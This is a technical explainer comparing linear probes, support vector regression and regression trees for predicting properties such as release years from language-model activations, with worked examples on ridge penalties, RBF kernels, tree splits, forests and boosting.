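# Regression trees and support vector regression compared with linear probes

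## Probes and the linear baseline

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. For example, a probe might predict a song's release year from a language model's internal activity as it processes the song's title. If the probe predicts the year well for songs outside its training data, the language model's internal state carries information about release years, even when nobody has asked the model for a date.

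Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the internal state by a weight and add up the results. Support vector regression and regression trees also predict one number from many others, but support vector regression can fit smooth curved relationships, while regression trees divide the data by a series of yes-or-no thresholds. Both can capture patterns that a weighted sum cannot, but a network's internal state contains so many numbers that this flexibility may hurt predictions as much as it helps. Few researchers have fitted all three to the same language-model data, so some of the evidence comes from related work on probes that sort inputs into categories, probes that are small neural networks, and the decoding of brain recordings.

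### Activations and probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, the layers add information from earlier text to each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the sentence.

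An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one input position, and its coordinates are the numbers in that vector. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Researchers who probe language models usually take activations from the residual stream.

To train a probe, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the network and saves one activation for each, along with the correct value of the target, the property that the probe is to predict. A fitting procedure then adjusts the probe's parameters until its predictions come close to those values. The network's parameters stay frozen, so whatever the probe extracts was already in the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the network as a function $f$, its activation at layer $l$ for input $x$ as $f_l(x)$, and the probe as a second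 function $g$ from $f_l(x)$ to the property. This notation makes clear that the score depends on $g$ and on the probing dataset as well as on $f$, so changing the probe can change the result even when the network stays the same.

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies in which researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many locations, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they tested.

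That fall occurs because each layer makes the information about the photograph easier to extract, even though no layer can add information that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion. A printout of the raw bytes holds more information than the picture itself, but only the picture would help a person recognize the lion and escape.

### Release years from 4,096 coordinates

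For example, a researcher might have 5,000 prompts, each naming a song, film or book and its creator, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". She runs each prompt through a language model and saves the 4,096-dimensional residual-stream vector at the last token. The target is the year of release, between 1950 and 2020. She holds out 1,000 prompts at random and trains on the other 4,000.

This is a scaled-down version of an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who probed the Llama-2 family of open language models for dates and places in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. The smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 coordinates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits a more elaborate probe to 29,503 of the works in their release-year data, half for training and half for testing. The scaled-down version is harder in one respect, because it has slightly more coordinates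 than training prompts, which causes trouble for every kind of probe, including the linear one.

A linear probe predicts the year as a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant:

$$\hat y = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{4096}x_{4096}$$

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that make the sum of squared errors on the training prompts as small as possible. Put the training activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, and the years in a list $y$. If the researcher first subtracts the average from each column and from the years, the constant drops out and the solution is

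$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The formula works only if $X^\top X$ has an inverse. It has none when $X$ has 4,000 rows and 4,096 columns, because 4,000 equations can't uniquely determine 4,096 unknowns, just as two equations can't uniquely determine three unknowns.

Suppose, for example, that a linear probe is trained on two prompts with three coordinates each, and that years are counted from 1950. The first prompt has the activation (1, 0, 2) and the target 25; the second has (0, 1, 1) and the target 40. The weights (25, 40, 0) reproduce both targets exactly, but so do the weights $(25-2t,\ 40-t,\ t)$ for any number $t$. For a third prompt with the activation (0, 0, 1), the probe predicts $t$, which is 1950 if $t$ is 0 and 2950 if $t$ is 1,000. The training data don't determine $t$, so they give no reason to prefer one of these predictions. The targets don't have to be correct for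 an exact fit either, since some set of weights would still reproduce them if 25 and 40 were swapped or both were replaced with random numbers.

The researcher with 4,000 prompts is in the same position. If no training activation is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights reproduces all 4,000 years without error, and another set does the same after she shuffles the years among the titles. Hastie (2020) states the general result in *Ridge Regularization*. When there are more coordinates than examples, infinitely many least-squares solutions exist, all with zero error on the training data. The researcher therefore learns nothing about the network from a perfect training score.

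### Scoring on held-out prompts

The 1,000 prompts that the researcher put aside supply the test. The usual score for a numerical target is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true year of test prompt $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average year in the test set. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting $\bar y$ scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

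R² has no unit, and the size of error it implies depends on how spread out the data are. If the test years have a standard deviation of 20 years, an R² of 0.75 corresponds to a typical error of 10 years. The same 10-year error on works with a standard deviation of 10 years would give an R² of 0. R² is also lower when predictions are in the right order but too early or too late, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark also report a rank correlation. Other studies give the error in the target's own units. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes to predict how many tokens a language model has still to write. It reports the average error in tokens and compares it with that of a baseline that always predicts the median.

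Held-out data give a fair estimate of a probe's performance only if they weren't used to make any choices about the probe. Researchers commonly train one probe per layer and keep the best. If they compare dozens of layers on the test set, the best score is partly luck. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, avoid this by choosing the layer on a separate validation set and using the test set once. Their linear probes predict the logarithm of a number that appears in the text, and reach an R² above 0.998 on synthetic prompts.

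Even a clean test shows only how a probe performs on data like its training data. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on numerals from the same synthetic set in one notation (580, say, as against 5.8 × 10²) and tested them on the other. R² fell to 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation was used for training. A probe trained on scientific papers reached an R² of 0.51 on numbers in such papers. A random split would have hidden the drop between notations. A stricter test leaves out a whole block of data, as Gurnee and Tegmark did when they trained without any works from a given decade and then tested on works from that decade.

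### What the ridge penalty does

Among the infinitely many perfect fits, one natural pick is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares. In the three-coordinate case it is (−5, 25, 15), and the third prompt then gets a sensible-looking 1965. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out how this minimum-norm fit does on new data. They assume, for their simplest result, that the coordinates are independent with equal variance and that the target really is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Write $\gamma$ for the number of coordinates divided by the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise and $r^2$ for the sum of squares of the true weights. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the expected squared error on new examples, not counting the noise in their own targets, approaches

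$$r^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}$$

For the release-year data, $\gamma$ is 4,096/4,000, or 1.024, and the second term is almost 42 times the noise variance. Suppose the signal is five times as strong as the noise, so that a probe with the true weights would score an R² of 0.83. By this formula, the minimum-norm fit scores about −6. The researcher could raise that to about 0.25 by discarding half of her training prompts, since $\gamma$ would then be 2.05 and the second term would shrink to less than one noise variance. The error is highest when the number of coordinates equals the number of examples, and it falls on either side.

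The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the spike the interpolation peak and cautions that the formula applies to this idealised model. Real activations have strongly correlated coordinates, so the figures above indicate a risk but don't predict results on real activations.

Ridge regression removes the spike by charging for large weights. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty,

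$$\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad\text{with the solution}\qquad \hat w_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the researcher sets and $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding $\lambda I$ guarantees that the inverse exists, so there is now exactly one answer. By convention the constant $b$ escapes the penalty.

Hastie shows where the improvement comes from. Any set of training activations splits into perpendicular directions, each with a number $d$ that measures how far the activations spread along it. The minimum-norm fit multiplies the release years' component along each direction by $1/d$, while ridge regression multiplies it by $d/(d^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda$ at 1, the multiplier stays at about 0.01 for a direction with a spread of 100, but drops from 100 to about 0.01 for a direction with a spread of 0.01. The penalty therefore nearly removes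 the contribution of directions along which the training activations hardly vary, where a few odd release years can otherwise produce very large weights.

The penalty pulls the fitted years towards the average, so a 1951 recording tends to come out too late and a 2019 film too early. Too large a $\lambda$ makes all the predictions nearly the same, and too small a one brings the spike back. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the probe on part of the training data, scoring it on the rest, and keeping the value that does best. Gurnee and Tegmark use leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time and takes little computation with ridge regression. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the setting of the formula above, ridge regression with a well-chosen $\lambda$ beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of coordinates to examples, and that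 leave-one-out cross-validation finds such a $\lambda$ when the dataset is large. When the signal lies along a few strong directions and coordinates far outnumber examples, the best penalty may be close to zero and the advantage can vanish.

A fair comparison with a nonlinear probe needs a tuned ridge regression as the linear baseline. Unpenalised least squares is too easy to beat because it overfits with 4,096 coordinates and only 4,000 prompts.

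### Why linear probes became the default

Much of the case for linear probes rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known version, from Elhage and colleagues (2022), is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If a network represents release year this way, a weighted sum is the right tool to recover it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) find that counterexamples have already refuted the claim that all features are represented this way. They also find that many papers still cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it on their own case.

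Belinkov cites early authors who also preferred simple probes out of caution. A flexible probe might compute the target from pieces of information that the network never combines, and a linear probe is less able to do so.

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming linearity specify the model, layer, feature, data and tolerated error. By this standard, release year is linearly accessible at a given layer if a linear probe recovers it from held-out prompts to a stated accuracy. This is a weaker claim than the hypothesis makes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between whether a network stores a feature as a direction and whether a linear map can recover it.

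### Prediction, form and use

Someone who replaces a linear probe with a support vector or tree probe may want to know how well the activations predict the target, in what form the network encodes it, or whether the network uses it.

For prediction alone, the held-out score decides. An engineer who needs release years from activations should take whichever probe gets closest, whatever its shape.

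If a nonlinear function predicts the years much better than a weighted sum does, from the same activations and with equally careful tuning, then some of the information is not linearly accessible. This comparison depends heavily on how the researcher expresses the target. Yuchi and colleagues predicted the logarithm of each number, and a probe that is linear in the logarithm is far from linear in the number itself.

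A probe's held-out score cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe found, as Gurnee and Tegmark note about their own probes. To test this, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe its output. Merzouk and colleagues did this by adding their probe's direction to the residual stream of one model, and its answers grew longer.

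## Support vector regression as a probe

Ridge regression squares every error, so a few wrong dates in the training data can change its weights a lot. Support vector regression (SVR) counts an error below a set tolerance as zero and penalises a larger one only in proportion to the excess. With this change alone, SVR is still a linear probe. It becomes nonlinear with the addition of a kernel, a function that scores how similar two activations are. Papers use the name SVR for both versions.

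### The tolerance loss

Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, define the loss for an error $\xi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ as

$$|\xi|_\varepsilon=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |\xi|\le\varepsilon\\ |\xi|-\varepsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the researcher with the 5,000 songs, films and books records release dates in decades and chooses a tolerance of 0.5, or five years. If the probe's date is off by 0.3 for a song and 1.2 for a film, the losses are 0 and 0.7. Squared loss would give 0.09 and 1.44. If someone has typed 1875 for 1975 in the training data, a probe that predicts the right year has an error of 10, so the loss is 9.5 with the tolerance and 100 with squared loss.

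An example's pull on the weights depends on how fast its loss changes with the error. Under squared loss this rate grows with the error, so the mistyped date pulls more than eight times as hard as the film. Under the tolerance loss the two pull equally hard, and the song doesn't pull at all. Readers can try this on the interactive plot in *Support Vector Regression*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA. New points inside the tolerance don't move the fitted line, and distant outliers move it much less than they would move a ridge fit.

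SVR therefore suits data with some badly wrong labels. If the noise is closer to normal, squared loss is the better match. R² is also computed from squared errors, so comparing the probes by R² slightly favours ridge regression.

### Support vectors

For a linear probe, SVR chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i |y_i-w\cdot x_i-b|_\varepsilon$$

The first term is the ridge penalty again. The researcher sets $C$, and a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty, the opposite of ridge regression's $\lambda$. With a tolerance of zero and a very large $C$, linear SVR gives the minimum-norm fit, which did very badly when the number of coordinates was close to the number of prompts. $C$ therefore needs as much tuning as $\lambda$.

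The two training prompts from the earlier example show what the tolerance does. Their activations were (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and their targets were 25 and 40 years after 1950. With a tolerance of five years and a large $C$, SVR finds the weights (−1.67, 1.67, −1.67) and the constant 35. It predicts 30 and 35, so each error is exactly five years. A fit with no tolerance would need weights three times as large to predict 25 and 40 exactly.

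These weights are −1.67 times the first activation plus 1.67 times the second. Smola and Schölkopf show that the solution always has this form: a sum of the training activations, each multiplied by a coefficient $\beta_i$. The coefficients add up to zero and lie between $-C$ and $C$. A prompt whose error is below the tolerance gets a coefficient of zero, so deleting it would not change the probe. A prompt whose error exceeds the tolerance gets $C$ or $-C$, however large the error. The prompts with nonzero coefficients are called the support vectors.

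The prediction for a new activation $x$ is then

$$f(x)=\sum_i \beta_i\,k(x_i,x)+b$$

where $k(x_i,x)$ is the dot product of the two activations in the linear case. Kernel SVR puts a different similarity function in its place.

### From linear SVR to kernels

A researcher could also make a linear probe nonlinear by giving it extra inputs, such as all the products of two coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates there are 8,390,656 such products, counting squares. A kernel gives the same result without computing them. For two coordinates, Smola and Schölkopf use the map

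$$\Phi(x_1,x_2)=(x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$$

The dot product of two mapped vectors equals the square of the original dot product. For (1, 2) and (3, 1), the original dot product is 5, and the mapped vectors give 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. SVR needs only dot products for training and prediction, so replacing each one with its square fits a function that is quadratic in the activation's coordinates and linear in their products. Any function can serve as a kernel if it equals a dot product after some map.

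Linear SVR predicts with a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it is a linear probe by the definition used here. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), which probes language models for properties of the chemical elements, fits SVR with a linear kernel and rightly calls it linear probing. But the documentation for *SVR* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives a nonlinear kernel as the default. If a paper reports "SVR" without naming the kernel, readers can't tell whether the probe was linear.

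Kernel ridge regression predicts with the same kind of sum but trains with squared loss. If $K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training activations, its coefficients are

$$\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

Fitting kernel ridge regression takes one matrix calculation, whereas SVR needs an iterative optimiser. Almost every training prompt gets a nonzero coefficient in kernel ridge regression, because squared loss is zero only for an exact fit. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses kernel ridge regression inside a Recursive Feature Machine, a probe that also learns which directions should count in the similarity. Results for kernel ridge regression are good evidence about what a kernel can do, but they don't show how SVR's tolerance loss performs.

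### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

scikit-learn's default is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2),\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. With a narrow bandwidth (a large $\gamma$), each support vector affects predictions only nearby, and the probe can fit very uneven functions. With a wide bandwidth, distant support vectors also contribute, and the fitted function is smooth.

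The effect of a given $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the data. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) fits kernel ridge regression with $\gamma = 1$ after rescaling every embedding (the vector that a model computes for a sound clip) to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is at most 4, so similarities range from 0.018 to 1, and two perpendicular vectors have a similarity of 0.135.

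The same $\gamma$ would be useless on 4,096 standardised coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the coordinates are independent, the squared distance between two activations averages 8,192, and exp(−8,192) is effectively zero. Each training prompt is then similar only to itself, so the probe can fit the training years exactly but predicts the constant $b$ for every new prompt.

To avoid this, scikit-learn divides by the number of coordinates, $d$. Its default $\gamma$ is $1/(d v)$, where $v$ is the variance of all the entries in the data. Here, that comes to 1/4,096.

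### Why an RBF fit can be almost linear

The default $\gamma$ solves the scale problem but exposes another, which is that similarities can barely differ between pairs when there are many coordinates. For normally distributed coordinates, the variance of the squared distance is eight times the number of coordinates. *Cubit* (2026) uses this fact to choose a bandwidth for a modified transformer. With 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation is 181, only about 2% of the average of 8,192. Multiplied by the default $\gamma$, the squared distance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.044, so nearly every pair of activations has a similarity close to exp(−2), or 0.135. The middle half of all pairs fall between 0.131 and 0.139. With only two coordinates, the middle half would range from 0.06 to 0.56 under the same rule.

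The exponential curve is almost straight over so short a range. Replacing it with its tangent at 2 gives

$$k(x_i,x)\approx 0.135\left(3-\gamma\|x_i\|^2-\gamma\|x\|^2+2\gamma\,x_i\cdot x\right)$$

SVR multiplies each of these by $\beta_i$ and adds them up. The $\beta_i$ sum to zero, so the 3 and the $\|x\|^2$ term cancel. This leaves a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$, which is a linear probe.

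The tangent leaves an error of roughly 2% of the variation in a typical pair's similarity, but 4,000 prompts form about eight million pairs, and small errors might add up. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved that they don't if the number of examples and the number of coordinates grow in proportion, the activations are linear mixtures of independent variables, and the variance in every direction stays bounded. The table of similarities then approaches one built from ordinary dot products, a constant, terms that depend only on the activations' lengths, and a fixed addition to the diagonal. Do and Vu (2012), in *The spectrum of random kernel matrices*, extended a weaker form of the result, about the overall distribution of the table's eigenvalues, to much less smooth kernels.

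El Karoui discusses kernel versions of principal component analysis and similar methods rather than SVR. The result is still relevant to SVR, because training uses the activations only through this table. For the default $\gamma$, the diagonal addition is 0.59 and the multiplier on the scaled dot products is 0.27. Kernel ridge regression adds its penalty $\lambda$ to the same diagonal, so on such data it behaves much like linear ridge regression with an extra penalty that the researcher did not choose.

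SVR's default $C$ of 1 can do more damage. Suppose the researcher leaves the dates in years, with a standard deviation of 20. No coefficient can exceed 1, so by the approximation above, the predictions for new prompts have a standard deviation of at most about half a year. R² would be close to zero even if the activations encoded the dates perfectly. She can avoid this by standardising the target and choosing $C$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation.

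### Correlated coordinates

Real activations don't have 4,096 independent coordinates. If most of the variance lies along a few directions, distances vary more and the kernel has more of its curve to work with. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) measures the spread in the residual stream with the participation ratio:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component. The ratio equals the number of coordinates if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance lies along a single line.

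For normally distributed activations with the default bandwidth, the standard deviation of $\gamma$ times the squared distance is $\sqrt{8/PR}$. A ratio of 4,096 gives the earlier value of 0.044. A ratio of 20 would give 0.63, and similarities within one standard deviation of the average distance would range from 0.07 to 0.25. The tangent approximates the curve poorly over that range, so an RBF probe could fit a function that a linear probe can't.

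Language models may well be closer to the second case. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the intrinsic dimension of activations peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. This is a local measure, roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring activations differ, and it can be much smaller than the participation ratio. For example, a curve that winds through hundreds of coordinates has an intrinsic dimension of 1, though its variance may be spread over all of them. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that intrinsic dimension peaks in early to middle layers, so an RBF probe may be close to linear at one layer and not at another.

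El Karoui suggests a check that takes a few lines of code. The researcher plots the squared lengths of her activations, then the dot products between pairs of activations, with both divided by the number of coordinates. If the lengths don't cluster around one value, or the dot products don't cluster around zero, the theory probably doesn't describe her data.

She should also check each coordinate's mean, because scikit-learn's default uses the variance of all entries pooled together. If one coordinate stays near 640 while the other 4,095 have mean 0 and variance 1, the pooled variance is about 101. Most similarities then rise to about 0.98, and the fit is even closer to linear. Standardising each coordinate first prevents this, but it also makes coordinates that hardly vary count as much in the distance as the rest.

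### Predictions far from the training data

As an activation moves away from all the training activations, its RBF similarity to each of them goes to zero, and the SVR prediction approaches the constant $b$. A linear probe's prediction keeps changing at a constant rate along any given direction.

Suppose that activations have one coordinate, that training prompts lie at 0, 1, 2, ..., 7, and that the release year is 1950 plus ten times the coordinate. A linear probe predicts 2070 for a new prompt at 12. An RBF probe with a bandwidth of 1 can fit the training years just as well, but at 12 its similarity to the nearest training prompt is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so it predicts $b$, which is 1985 here because the data are symmetric about that year. Kernel ridge regression as written in *Catching rationalization in the act* has no constant, so its predictions return to zero far from the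 training data. If the researcher didn't subtract the average year before training, it would predict a release year of about 0 for a song whose activations are far enough from those of the training prompts.

With 4,096 coordinates, the change can be abrupt. If a new kind of prompt produces activations at three times the usual squared distance from the training activations, their similarities fall from exp(−2) to exp(−6), and each support vector contributes about 1/55 as much.

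This affects tests like Gurnee and Tegmark's, which leave out all the works from one decade. If the missing decade is the 1980s, the training set has activations from before and after it, so an RBF probe can interpolate. If it is the last decade in the data, and the activations move further along the direction that separates earlier years, a linear probe can predict dates later than any in its training set, while an RBF probe's predictions return towards $b$. A worse score for the RBF probe on that test might reflect the kernel's shape rather than how the network encodes dates. But extrapolation may also produce errors, such as a linear probe predicting the year 2400 for a prompt that names no work.

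### Kernel versions of the structural probe

The best-known use of the RBF kernel in probing language models is for grammar. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that, for words with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, the length of $Bh_i-Bh_j$ is close to their distance in the tree. To recover the tree, an algorithm starts from one word and repeatedly adds the closest word not yet connected, as *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes.

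White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked why this information should be linear. They kept the matrix $B$ and measured distance with a kernel. For the RBF kernel, the squared distance becomes

$$d^2=2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\|Bh_i-Bh_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This probe has the same number of trained parameters as the linear one. It tests whether the kernel used in SVR helps, but it isn't SVR, because it learns $B$ by gradient descent and has no support vectors.

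The probes were trained on activations from multilingual BERT, an early transformer that handles many languages, using up to 12,000 sentences in each of six languages. They were scored on the percentage of correct links in the recovered tree and on the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words.

| Language | Links correct, linear | Links correct, RBF | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, RBF |
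|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39% | 60.99% | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96% | 62.77% | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90% | 63.08% | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63% | 71.87% | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52% | 56.96% | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87% | 61.67% | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe recovered more links in all six languages, and every gain was statistically significant, but the rank correlation fell in three. White and colleagues attribute the difference to the kernel's limited range. The squared distance can't exceed 2, while words in a long sentence may be ten links apart. Training therefore concentrates on nearby words, which determine the links, and does less to order the longer distances correctly. The kernel flattens at large distances, which is also why an RBF regression returns to its constant.

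White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. On links, a polynomial kernel beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language, so flexibility alone doesn't account for the RBF kernel's gain. They suggest that the RBF kernel works because it resembles attention, the operation that sets how much each word in a transformer draws on every other word. Attention takes the exponential of a dot product, which matches the RBF formula up to a constant if all the projected vectors have length 1. The match is loose because attention uses a different matrix for each of the two words, while the probe uses one for both. The published scores also don't separate the effect of the kernel from that of the regularisation used with it.

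Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, report that they couldn't reproduce the 2021 results because they found the distance calculation unclear. They designed a simpler probe that applies the nonlinear function to each word separately and then takes the distance between the results. On English sentences, using the last layer, their RBF version got 69.71% of links right in BERT against 66.65% for the linear probe, and 60.77% against 60.10% in the larger BERT model. They report no significance test, and the second gap is small enough to be due to chance. Their formula also turns each word into a single number, so it no longer compares pairs with an RBF kernel. For these reasons, the result gives little independent support to White and colleagues' finding.

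Most later work has kept the linear map. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) also reads the type of grammatical relation from the direction between two projected words, but still uses a linear transformation and ordinary distance. *Derivational Probing* uses the original structural probe to trace how trees form across layers. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares that probe with a higher-capacity variant, also linear, and finds that their scores largely mirror each other. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) lists White and colleagues' probe among several nonlinear ones. It also cites evidence that syntax probes can fail on grammatical sentences whose content words have been replaced with nonsense, so some of their success may come from word meanings, a problem that a kernel doesn't fix.

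## Regression trees and tree ensembles as probes

A regression tree divides activations into groups with a series of thresholds on single coordinates, such as "coordinate 812 is at most 0.4", and predicts the average target of the training examples in each group. Each prediction uses only a few of an activation's coordinates, whereas linear and kernel probes use all of them.

### Growing a tree

Suppose that a researcher has six songs whose activations have only two coordinates:

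| Song | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1960 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1962 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 1964 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1990 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 2010 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 1994 |

The average year is 1980, and the squared differences from it add up to 2,176. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the songs in two with a threshold on one coordinate. Thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring values, so there are five for each coordinate. For each threshold, the algorithm predicts the average year on each side and adds up the squared errors.

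The best threshold on $x_1$ is 3.5, which separates A, B and C (average 1962) from D, E and F (average 1998) and reduces the squared error to 232. The best threshold on $x_2$ is 5.5, which separates E from the rest and leaves an error of 1,096. The algorithm therefore splits on $x_1$, and this one split explains 89% of the variance in the training years.

The general rule, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* gives it, is to choose the coordinate $j$ and threshold $t$ that minimise

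$$G(j,t)=\frac{n_L}{n}H_L+\frac{n_R}{n}H_R$$

Here $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of examples on the two sides, $n$ is their total, and $H_L$ and $H_R$ are each side's average squared difference from its own mean.

The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. Among D, E and F, the best split is on $x_2$ at 4.5, which separates E (2010) from D and F (1992 on average). This split reduces the total squared error from 232 to 16. The tree now has three final groups, or leaves, with the predictions 1962, 1992 and 2010. For a new song with the activation (5, 2), $x_1$ is above 3.5 and $x_2$ is below 4.5, so the prediction is 1992.

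This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never revises an earlier one. Finding the best possible tree takes too much computation to be practical. The greedy search can fail when two coordinates matter only in combination, as in an exclusive-or target, because neither coordinate looks useful for the first split.

### Stopping and pruning

Without a stopping rule, the algorithm can keep splitting until every song has its own leaf. The training error is then zero, which is as uninformative as it was for the unpenalised linear probe. The researcher can prevent this by limiting the number of successive splits (the depth) or by requiring a minimum number of examples in each leaf. The scikit-learn documentation suggests starting with a depth of three and at least five examples per leaf.

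She can also grow a large tree and prune it, removing splits that contribute little. Cost-complexity pruning minimises

$$R_\alpha(T)=R(T)+\alpha|T|$$

where $R(T)$ is the tree's average squared error on the training data, $|T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf. In the tree for the six songs, the second split adds one leaf and lowers the average squared error from 38.7 to 2.7. That is a gain of 36, so pruning keeps the split if $\alpha$ is 10 and removes it if $\alpha$ is 50. Like ridge regression's $\lambda$, $\alpha$ needs tuning by cross-validation.

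### Random forests

Small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees.

Averaging the trees helps only if they make different errors. *Random Projection Forests* (Tomita, Browne and colleagues, 2015) describes the two kinds of randomness that make them differ. First, each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the training data. A sample of 4,000 draws from 4,000 prompts contains about 2,530 different prompts, some more than once. Second, each split considers only a random subset of the coordinates, so the trees don't all split on the same coordinate first.

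If each tree's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the average over $T$ trees has an error variance of

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{1-\rho}{T}\sigma^2$$

With 100 trees, this variance is 0.505$\sigma^2$ if the correlation between trees is 0.5 and 0.109$\sigma^2$ if it is 0.1. Adding more trees to the first forest cannot reduce its variance below 0.5$\sigma^2$.

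Considering fewer coordinates at each split makes the trees less alike, but it also makes each tree worse. An older version of the scikit-learn documentation recommends considering the square root of the number of coordinates for classification and all of them for regression. With 4,096 activation coordinates, the square root rule means each split considers 64 at random, so if only one coordinate predicts the target, it is available at about one split in 64.

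### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. For squared loss, it starts by predicting the average target value for every example. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds that tree's predictions multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate, and repeats with the new errors.

For the six songs, the starting prediction is 1980. If each tree has one split, the first tree splits on $x_1$ at 3.5 and predicts an error of −18 for A, B and C and +18 for the others. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predictions become 1971 and 1989. Song E now has the largest error, 21 years, and the second tree splits on $x_2$ at 5.5 to separate it from the rest. E's prediction rises to 1999.5, while D's and F's fall to 1986.9.

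scikit-learn's *Ensembles* notes that trees of depth $h$ can capture interactions among up to $h$ coordinates. With one split per tree, the boosted prediction is therefore a sum of separate functions, each of a single coordinate. A linear function has this form too, so boosting can approximate a linear probe with a large number of small steps. XGBoost, a fast implementation of boosting, is among the probes that Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, uses to predict from a language model's activations whether its code is correct.

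### Predictions outside the training range

A regression tree predicts the average of some of its training targets, and a forest averages its trees' predictions. Neither can predict a value above the highest training target or below the lowest.

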